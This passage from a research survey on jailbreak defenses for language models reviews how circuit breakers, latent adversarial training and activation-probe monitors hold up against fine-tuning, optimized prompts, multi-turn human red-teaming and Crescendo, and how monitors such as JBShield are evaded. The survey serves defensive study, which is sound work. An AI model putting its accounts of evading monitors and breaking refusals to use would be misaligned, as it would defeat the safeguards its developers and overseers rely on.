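Most of these results leave out harmful fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do. Abu Shairah and colleagues and Truong tested only removal of the refusal direction, and Muhamed and colleagues excluded gradient-based fine-tuning from their threat model. Brugere and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it didn't distinguish the defenses. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defense. Every other defense scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven did worse than no defense.

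Kuo and colleagues tested fine-tuning and abliteration attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% on the original model. They then combined ART with TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. Against the combination, fine-tuning succeeded 43.0% of the time and abliteration 67.0%. Abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR alone in this experiment, but only 26% in an earlier one on the same model and benchmark, so the results depend heavily on the setup.

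Russinovich tested whether fine-tuning could repair the edited Qwen3-14B's wrong answers. Training on harmless data reduced the share of answers with a fatal flaw from 83.4% to 42.4%, but it mostly made the answers vaguer, and the share of critical details that the model stated correctly stayed at about 16%. Training on hazardous answers from a different model, whose refusal had already been removed, raised that share to 38%, below the 53% that the edited model reached without the defense. An undefended model given the same training also reached 38%, so both models seem to have learned mainly from the supplied answers. An attacker who can obtain those answers already has access to another model that will answer hazardous questions.

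## Retests of the defenses by independent attackers

Most of the success rates given so far for prompt attacks come from people who built the defense or a competing one. They usually ran published attacks with default settings, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. Other researchers have since attacked the finished models. They focused on circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) because anyone can download Llama-3-8B with either defense.

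### Attacks on the input embeddings

Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks on models with circuit breakers succeeded 9.6% of the time for Llama-3-8B and 15.7% for Mistral-7B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that these rates were too low. The attack had no limit on how far it could move the embeddings, and in other areas of machine learning an unlimited attack on continuous inputs should succeed every time, so a low rate suggests a weak attack rather than a strong defense. With full access to the weights, Schwinn and Geisler made three simple changes to the original attack and reached a 100% success rate.

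### Optimized prompts

Prompt attacks are a fairer test because the attacker can change only the text. Days after the circuit breaker models were released, Thompson and Sklar (2024) noted in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that the attacks in the original evaluation tried to make the model begin with a stock phrase agreeing to the request. They used the model's weights to optimize prompts for other openings, and the fourth opening they tried worked. They tested this attack on a single request, so the result shows that a weakness exists but not how common it is. They also reported that prompts optimized to produce chosen internal activations broke the model easily, even when the prompts had to be fluent.

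In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 200 HarmBench requests, again with access to the weights. Ordinary GCG can make an agreeing opening very likely and still fail, because the model may go on to give a harmless answer. They used REINFORCE-GCG instead, with HarmBench's classifier both guiding the search and judging the results. Compared with ordinary GCG, this raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on the original Llama-3-8B and from 2% to 23% on the version with circuit breakers. The abstract gives 50% for circuit breakers, but that figure covers only requests on which the researchers had already broken the original model, and they started those searches from the harmful answers it had given.

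In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against circuit breakers, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, using a score for each prompt's result. This attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they used, and they checked the successes by hand. It needs feedback on each prompt but no gradients from the target.

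LAT did no better against prompts from a different kind of generator. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) used a language model that fills in a plausible prompt for a given answer and needs no access to the target's weights. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the attack made 2,000 random restarts per target and succeeded 100% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B, 93% with circuit breakers and 91% with LAT. The requests came from JailbreakBench and the judge from StrongREJECT. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) found that such prompts, made for the original Llama-3-8B, also transferred to other models much better than GCG suffixes did. The five target models included the LAT and circuit breaker versions.

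The evidence on ReFAT is weaker, because it comes mostly from developers of competing defenses who trained their own versions.

### People and long conversations

Human attackers needed much less access. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired people experienced in testing systems by attacking them, known as red-teamers. The red-teamers used a chat window and could choose from three settings for the randomness of the answers, but they could not prefill answers or see the model's probabilities. Up to three people worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a second person and GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful.

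The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. In the automated column, a request counts as broken if any of six attacks, including GCG and PAIR, worked. DeRTa is a form of refusal training that also teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer.

| Defense | Human attackers | Any of six automated attacks | Minutes per successful human attack |
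|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 (developers' tests) | 16.5 |

The comparison is uneven because the human attackers could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had only one turn. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues didn't have the red-teamers attack the original Llama-3-8B, so the study doesn't measure how much each defense helped. One red-teamer found LAT only marginally harder to break than the ordinary model, while others called it one of the hardest they had faced.

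Automated scores were a poor guide to the human results. Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other methods, had looked almost unbreakable under automated attack, yet people broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers alone. Li and colleagues also tested RMU, the unlearning method that preceded circuit breakers, on 43 questions about biosecurity. Given 240 hours in total, the red-teamers recovered the removed knowledge on more questions than all six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points.

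The activations partly show why conversations work so well as attacks. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually approaches the harmful request. They automated it with a language model that needed only chat access, ran it 20 times for each of ten requests, and had a second language model score the answers. Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 54.2% of the time when the model had circuit breakers. The benefit varied greatly by request. With circuit breakers, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on a request about incendiary weapons but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on one about firearms. Rates like 7.1% are impossible with exactly 20 runs, so the researchers seem to have left some runs out. A ten-point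 difference in a sample of this size is only borderline evidence of any benefit.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained classifiers on the activations of single-turn examples from the circuit breaker and retain sets. The one for the defended model classified new examples with 99.9% accuracy. But when they applied it to the harmful answers at the end of five successful Crescendo conversations, the share of tokens it labeled harmful fell as more of the conversation was included before them. The share rose again when the same answer followed a direct request. So the same words can have different activations depending on what came before, and circuit breakers reroute only activations similar to those in their training data. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly be detecting some difference other than harm between its training examples and the Crescendo conversations.

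### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

Suppose J is 1 when an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. For a given request, let S be a fixed set of attack prompts and 𝒫 the set of all prompts an attacker could write. Then

$$\max_{P \in S} J(\text{LLM}(P)) \;\le\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\text{LLM}(P))$$

A fixed test measures how often a given set of attack prompts succeeds, while a determined attacker searches for any prompt that succeeds. Training can bring the success rate on that set to zero by teaching the model what its prompts have in common, and still leave a prompt outside the set that works.

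Nasr and colleagues recount that image classifiers trained on perturbations computed in advance, or with weak methods, failed quickly against attacks designed for the finished model. Adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimized new perturbations against the current model throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of perturbation it used. The problem is worse for text. Small changes to an image can be given a clear mathematical limit, and gradients search within that limit well, but nobody can define a similar limit for all the ways to phrase a request, and gradient searches over text are still unreliable.

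Shah and colleagues tested the same models against fixed jailbreak templates and a trained, adaptive attacker. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest attack success rate of their five undefended models against the templates, at 12.2%, but the trained attacker succeeded on 94% of requests. For Phi-4-reasoning, the template and trained-attacker success rates were 30.0% and 97% without a defense, and 0.0% and 15% with output consistency training. Some of the difference between the attacks comes from giving the trained attacker 40 tries per request. On Qwen3-1.7B with output consistency training, however, the trained attacker succeeded less often than the templates, 36% compared with 51.0%. A low success rate for one adaptive attack is therefore only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

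Developers have begun to test their own defenses against attacks optimized to defeat them. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a model against simulated jailbroken activations. On Mistral-7B, standard GCG succeeded 7.1% of the time, and two versions optimized against the defense succeeded 12.6% and 15.5% of the time. The defense kept most of its benefit, though Geisler and colleagues' results suggest that GCG with a better objective could succeed more often.

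### What training against perturbations covers

Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers as training on a fixed set of attacks. This isn't quite right, because the method trains on harmful answers rather than attack prompts. LAT fits the description even less well, because it optimizes its perturbations during training, as the successful image defenses did. People still broke LAT on three quarters of requests.

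Hu and colleagues offer an explanation. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss on prompt x and answer y under the worst allowed perturbation. A developer would like to lower its average over the true distribution q of prompts and answers, but can only lower the average over n training examples:

$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

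A better inner attack protects a wider area around each training prompt but does little for prompts far from all of them. In a one-dimensional example, if the training prompts are at 0 and 1 and perturbations are at most 0.2, training covers −0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1.2. A prompt at 0.5 has no protection, however well the developer optimizes the perturbations. Hu and colleagues argue that this is why a model can refuse an elaborate attack string and then answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. R2D2 fits this pattern, since training against GCG prompts protected it well against GCG but poorly against PAIR.

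To remedy this, Hu and colleagues widen the training data. They generated 1,600 varied prompts that fit known harmful answers, then trained against embedding perturbations of those prompts. They report considerably better robustness than with CAT, LAT or circuit breakers on 100 JailbreakBench requests. However, one of the test attacks uses the same kind of generator as the training data, which may explain part of the gain. They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M in size and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average (in total variation, which runs from 0 to 1), then the risk under generated prompts is within 2Mε of the true risk. This guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and ε is very hard to measure for all the prompts people might write.

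### Access to the weights

One objection to these retests is that users of a hosted model can't edit its embeddings. This is a good objection to Schwinn and Geisler's result, which is weak evidence about models that users can reach only through a chat window. For an open-weight model, the result adds little to an attacker's options, because anyone with the weights can also fine-tune refusal away. The result is mainly useful as a check on the original evaluation.

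The reply doesn't apply to the other results, because Li and colleagues' red-teamers had less access than many paying API customers, and Crescendo also uses ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues did not simulate a provider's ability to limit queries or ban suspicious accounts, but that protection comes from the hosting, not from circuit breakers or LAT.

### The attacker's cost

A defense can be useful if it makes attacks slower or more compute-intensive. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued that it would already be a strong result if attackers needed four times as many GCG runs per success, with targets chosen by hand. Another commenter replied that even a single case is informative about a security method, because the worst case matters more than the average.

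To measure how much harder a defense makes an attack, researchers have to run the attack with the same budget on the model with and without the defense. Geisler and colleagues did this with optimized suffixes, and circuit breakers cut the success rate by about two thirds, from 73% to 23%. Against Crescendo, which attacks through a conversation, circuit breakers cut the success rate by only about a sixth. They therefore seem to hinder optimized suffixes much more than conversational attacks.

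Such differences are hard to see in success rates when attackers get very many tries. With 2,000 independent tries per request, a 0.12% chance of success on each try already gives a success rate of about 91%. A model ten times as easy to break, with a 1.2% chance per try, would score almost exactly 100%, but the attacker would need an average of about 83 tries instead of 833. The difference between LAT (91%) and the original Llama-3-8B (100%) could be this large, though real requests vary in difficulty and the tries may not be independent. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and did not study how much the attacks needed, so their 100% can't be used to tell whether the defenses made attacks harder either.

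Even without a jailbreak, an attacker's success rate depends on the number of tries. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), plain harmful requests to Vicuna succeeded at least once for 58% of 100 goals with five tries and for 98% with 80. For Llama-3, the rate rose only from 16% to 27%.

Human attackers seem to need only modest effort. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, though this excludes time spent on failed attempts, and the red-teamers were professionals. They noticed that circuit breakers slowed them down, because a model that had produced gibberish often couldn't recover, and they had to restart or go back to an earlier point in the conversation. But someone with a harmful purpose usually needs answers to only a few requests and can spend far longer than half an hour on each.

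### Judges and incoherent answers

Circuit breakers often turn a harmful answer into nonsense, which a judge may count as a successful attack, so reported success rates may be too high. In Simko and colleagues' tests of the circuit breaker model, the success rates of both the embedding attack and REINFORCE-GCG were more than two thirds lower with StrongREJECT's judge than with HarmBench's classifier. Geisler and colleagues noticed that the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers. Their attack optimized for the verdict of the same judge that later scored it, so it may also have exploited that judge's mistakes.

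Repeated tries make false alarms more likely. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has about an 86% chance of flagging at least one of 2,000 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that may make up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, benefited particularly from such errors. Of 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, people agreed that only 1,437 were. (The percentages printed next to these counts in the paper are swapped.) Those answers came from models without these defenses, so the error rate for LAT or circuit breakers could differ. The same caution applies to the diffusion attack's results, which combine many tries with StrongREJECT's judge.

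But false alarms can't account for the results of the human red-teaming study, because its reviewers read the answers and GPT-4o then rejected 11.6% of the successes they had accepted against circuit breakers and 11.3% of those against LAT. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successes by hand. The 54.2% from Bullwinkel and colleagues is less certain because they found that their automatic scorer sometimes disagreed with their definition of success, but they carried out five attacks manually to confirm that the defended model could produce the harmful answers.

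### Combining defenses

If one defense misses 10% of attacks and a second independently misses 10%, only 1% get through both. The misses are no longer independent when an adaptive attacker searches for prompts that defeat both defenses. Cygnet's results are consistent with this, although Li and colleagues didn't test its components separately.

Luo and Han ran a broader study of combined defenses, with 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They included filters on prompts and answers and methods that modify the prompt, but not defenses that train the model. Using JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and HarmBench's classifier, they found that no single defense was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of quality on ordinary requests. Their attacks were single prompts from existing methods, chosen for their success on undefended models. The study therefore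 supports combining defenses against existing attacks, but it doesn't test an attacker who optimizes against the full combination.

Nasr and colleagues tested that kind of attacker and got past the models and filters even with several guardrails combined. They still consider filters a useful layer of defense, since filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

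## Studies and product reports of monitors that read activations

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. If a reading looks dangerous, the developer can block the answer, pass the conversation to a stronger classifier or steer the model toward refusal. The model keeps its full ability on everything the monitor lets through. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the monitor, so monitors mainly protect models that a company hosts.

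### How a linear probe works

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of an activation x by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The developer learns the weights w and the offset b from labeled examples, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5, for example, the activation (5, 5) has log-odds of 2, or a probability of about 88%. The activation (2, 1) has log-odds of −3, or about 5%. The probe flags an activation when its probability exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. A threshold of 50% flags only the first activation, and a threshold of 95% flags neither.

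Training optimizes w to distinguish two kinds of text, so w does not necessarily control what the model does. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that their probe's direction detected harm well but did not produce refusals when they amplified it.

Probes need very little compute because the model has already produced the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

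The circuit breakers paper by Zou and colleagues used probes for harmfulness as well as rerouting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tried both linear probes and probes with a small neural network. Probing and rerouting both depend on harmful text having recognizable activations. A probe detects those activations, and the developer decides how to respond and can change the detection threshold at any time. Rerouting changes the activations and has no threshold, so the developer has to retrain the model to make it stricter or more lenient. The advantage of rerouting is that it stays in the weights after release.

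### When false alarms outnumber attacks

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Since nearly all traffic to a popular model is harmless, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If π is the harmful share of traffic, r the share of harmful conversations the probe catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

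$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A stricter threshold might catch 70% of harmful conversations and flag 0.05% of harmless ones, which gives 70 real alarms and about 500 false ones.

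A second classifier can do better than a stricter threshold. Suppose the developer keeps the first threshold and sends all 10,089 flagged conversations to a slower model that confirms 95% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alarms. About 86 real attacks and 200 false alarms remain, and the slower model processes only 1% of the traffic.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a monitor that measures the activations at a prompt's last token along two directions. The first, for what its developers call the toxic concept, separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful requests. JBShield computes each direction from a single layer and flags a prompt only if the signals along both directions exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should show only the first signal, so JBShield relies on the model's own training to make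 it refuse. When JBShield detects both signals, a second part of the system strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal, which should restore the refusal.

The JBShield paper reported that GCG-based attacks never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, even when adapted to the defense. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a stronger adaptive attack on the same model, which got past the detector and obtained a harmful answer in up to 53.4% of cases, or up to 30.7% with mitigation. Both percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no suffix. The 53.4% is 47 of the 88 suffixes produced for 100 HarmBench requests.

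When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind, the attack's success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not fall steadily as they added examples. The weakness therefore did not come from an unlucky choice of calibration prompts.

Their replacement, representation trajectory verification (RTV), measures the refusal direction in several places. It computes the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 readings. It then measures how far this list is from the typical readings for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and takes the smaller distance:

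$$M = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f-\mu_c)}$$

Here c is either the harmless or the harmful group, μ_c is the group's average, and Σ_c describes how its readings vary together. This measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two readings both average 0.3, have a standard deviation of 0.1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with readings of 0.4 and 0.4 is at a distance of about 1.0, while one with readings of 0.4 and 0.2 is at about 4.5, even though every reading is 0.1 from its average. RTV therefore detects combinations of readings that ordinary prompts rarely produce, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

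Against the attack that broke JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It caught all 164 attack prompts at a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, and 133 of the 164 (81.1%) at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The second result matters more for a product, because a 5% rate would flag 50,000 of every million legitimate prompts. But it is only a rough estimate, because 1% of the test's 200 legitimate prompts is two.

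RTV did worse than JBShield on some older attacks. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts each detected on Llama-3-8B, with RTV set to a 5% false alarm rate.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack on JBShield | about 0 | 100 |
| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| Requests in Zulu | 99 | 100 |
| Requests in Base64 code | 97 | 100 |

The comparison gives JBShield an advantage, because it had 30 examples of each attack and assumes that the defender knows which kind of attack to expect. Still, RTV missed 42% of PAIR's fluent rewrites, which take far less expertise to produce than an optimized suffix.

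Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7.0% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Most searches ran almost to the limit of 600 steps, but the successful ones took an average of only 181, so a longer search of the same kind might not succeed much more often. A different kind of attack could do better, because attackers can shape activations to escape monitors of this type, including those that use the Mahalanobis distance.

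### Adding the refusal direction when a detector fires

A monitor can also trigger a change to the activations. Since adding the refusal direction to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too, Bosco and Srinivasan add it only when a probe judges the prompt harmful:

$$y' = \begin{cases} y + \alpha\,\hat{u} & \text{if } p > \theta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here y is what a layer is about to add to the residual stream, û is the refusal direction, α is the strength of the push and θ is the probe's threshold. The probe classifies each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt, the push lasts for the whole answer. Classifying every token would work badly, because the probe also classifies the tokens after a flagged prompt as harmful and would keep triggering.

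The main tests used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that passes information between tokens through a running summary instead of attention. An attack that tells the model how to begin its answer succeeded 98.0% of the time without the defense and 5.0% with it. The success rate of suffixes optimized to defeat the defense fell from 15.0% to 1.0%, and the probe fired on all 100 attack prompts. The same kind of adaptive attack did weaken the probe on a transformer.

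However, the method did no better than a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires, so all the protection comes from the probe. Steering might produce a more natural refusal, but its strength must be chosen carefully because steering too strongly makes the output incoherent.

Bosco and Srinivasan rotated the activation space of one model to line up with another's, and found that a harm probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B also worked on Falcon-Mamba. With only a few labeled examples from the new model, a direction carried over from Llama caught 11.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than one trained on those examples alone, at the same false-alarm rate of 5.0%. A developer could therefore reuse some of the work on a new model. The probes did worse on kinds of harm that were missing from their training data. When the researchers left out the hardest category of XSTest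 prompts, the AUROC on that category was 0.75 for the transferred probe and 0.78 for the model's own probe, compared with nearly 1 in the easier tests.

They also report that a direction estimated from a layer's fresh output controls refusal, but that one estimated from the residual stream makes the text degenerate, even in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This seems to conflict with the original refusal experiments, where Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with directions from the residual stream, perhaps because they had searched many layers and tokens for the best one.

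### Anthropic's probes for Claude

The most detailed product evidence comes from Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with one that reads each answer together with its prompt, then added a probe to reduce compute. The resulting system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

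The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels cover whole conversations. An exchange that turns harmful halfway through has a harmless first half, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that half as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they average the probe's log-odds over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. With a window of four, for example, scores of −4, −4, 8 and −4 average to −1. Second, they weight the loss at each token t by

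$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, which they used, and two positions that score −3 and 2, the first gets 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then hardly affects training. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty.

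The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to jailbreak a model. When it read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small separate model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes.

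In the production system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score combines their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused (%) |
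|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The last system needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested it in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which runs a system on real traffic to record what it would do. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. False alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, and presumably less, because some of the flagged exchanges were likely harmful.

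The evidence that the system is harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But at the single exchange classifier's rate, that many attempts would produce an average of 1.8 serious vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none about half the time. At the oldest system's rate, the average would be 3.7, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The probe clearly reduced the compute the system needs and probably didn't make it easier to break.

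### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are harder to avoid in this domain because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The researchers chose each threshold to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

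Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 tokens of a prompt score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score instead finds the request but also picks up harmless spikes, which are more likely in a long prompt. The researchers selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. All figures in the table are percentages.

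| Test | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, ordinary very long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
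| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.32 | 5.41 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The selected probe performs nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on many of these tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it misses about twice as many attacks that build up over several turns or are hidden in a story. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier had a similar weakness with Crescendo conversations.

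As at Anthropic, a combination worked best. The probe decided the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error than either model alone, although the error ranges overlap. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Kramár and colleagues write that these findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. The rates in the table come from prepared test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed probes fire or how many attacks they stop. The researchers also say their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

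### What else developers have disclosed

Anthropic has extended probes from weapons to cyberattacks. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes that read activations during a response to detect specific kinds of cyber misuse. At first the probes were for detection and investigation, and the announcement said real-time blocking might follow. It gave no figures for cost or accuracy. Anthropic later said it had expanded its probes to cover warning signs found in a study of how attackers use its models. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used probes to monitor three categories of cyber use by that model's vetted customers.

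Anthropic explains that the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 have a wide "safety margin", which blocks many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, but it doesn't say whether the classifiers read activations or text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent triggering than with Claude Opus 5. Since the classifiers may not read activations, these differences aren't evidence for or against probes.

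Anthropic also uses a text-based monitor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a short safety assessment after each of its responses. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for automatic blocking, but each assessment includes a priority score that helps people decide what to review. This method needs more compute than a probe because the model generates extra tokens, though it reuses the computation already done for the conversation.

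OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic such as biology, and a second classifier that takes more compute then looks for harm. They don't describe the first stage as an activation probe.

The Anthropic and Google papers document probes as product safeguards, but not LAT or circuit breakers. Cunningham and colleagues mention those two methods only as related research. The closest case to product use is Cygnet, which includes circuit breakers, but its published tests measured resistance to attack, not use by customers. A developer could train a commercial model with either method without announcing it, and users could not easily tell.

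## Dates and stated motives for the defenses

Some of these defenses are well described as responses to one of two failures of refusal. In 2023, GCG broke refusal through the prompt, and in 2024, researchers used the refusal direction to break it from inside the model. This description hardly fits latent adversarial training (LAT).

### How to tell what led to a defense

A defense published before a finding was not a response to it, unless its developers heard about the finding early. Even a later defense may have other origins, so publication dates can't establish a cause. Authors' stated reasons are more informative, but researchers usually write introductions after doing the work, and they may open with a dramatic failure to interest readers even if it did not prompt their research.

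The strongest evidence is a finding that forms part of the algorithm, because anyone can check what happens to the method without it. ReFAT's loss has one term for harmful requests with the refusal direction R removed from the activations H, and another for the same requests with it intact. If R is zero, the two terms merge:

$$-p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H - 0)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big]$$

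Without a refusal direction, ReFAT would be ordinary refusal training. This dependence doesn't prove that its developers learned of the direction from a particular paper. Checking whether a defense depends on the direction can also miss a real connection. Abu Shairah and colleagues designed their extended refusals to resist abliteration, but they trained on them by ordinary fine-tuning, with no refusal direction in the loss.

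Citations are much weaker evidence, because papers routinely cite related work. In the targeted LAT paper, Sheshadri and colleagues cite the single-direction paper twice, once in a list of work on altering activations and once as an example of analysis they leave to future work. Neither citation concerns how their method works.

### The order of publication

The single-direction result came out in stages. On December 8, 2023, Arditi posted *Refusal mechanisms* under the username andyrdt. It identified a few attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat that could make the model refuse harmless requests. In a comment, Arditi explained that switching these heads off did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, but subtracting their average "refusal signal" did. This subtraction was an early form of the later attack, for one model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) previewed the full result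 on April 27 in a second post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and Arditi and colleagues released the paper on June 17.

| Date | Attacks and findings | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GCG | |
| October 2023 | *Representation Engineering* | |
| December 2023 | First forum post on refusal in Llama-2 | |
| February 2024 | | R2D2 |
| March 2024 | | Untargeted LAT for language models |
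| April 27, 2024 | Forum preview of the single-direction result | |
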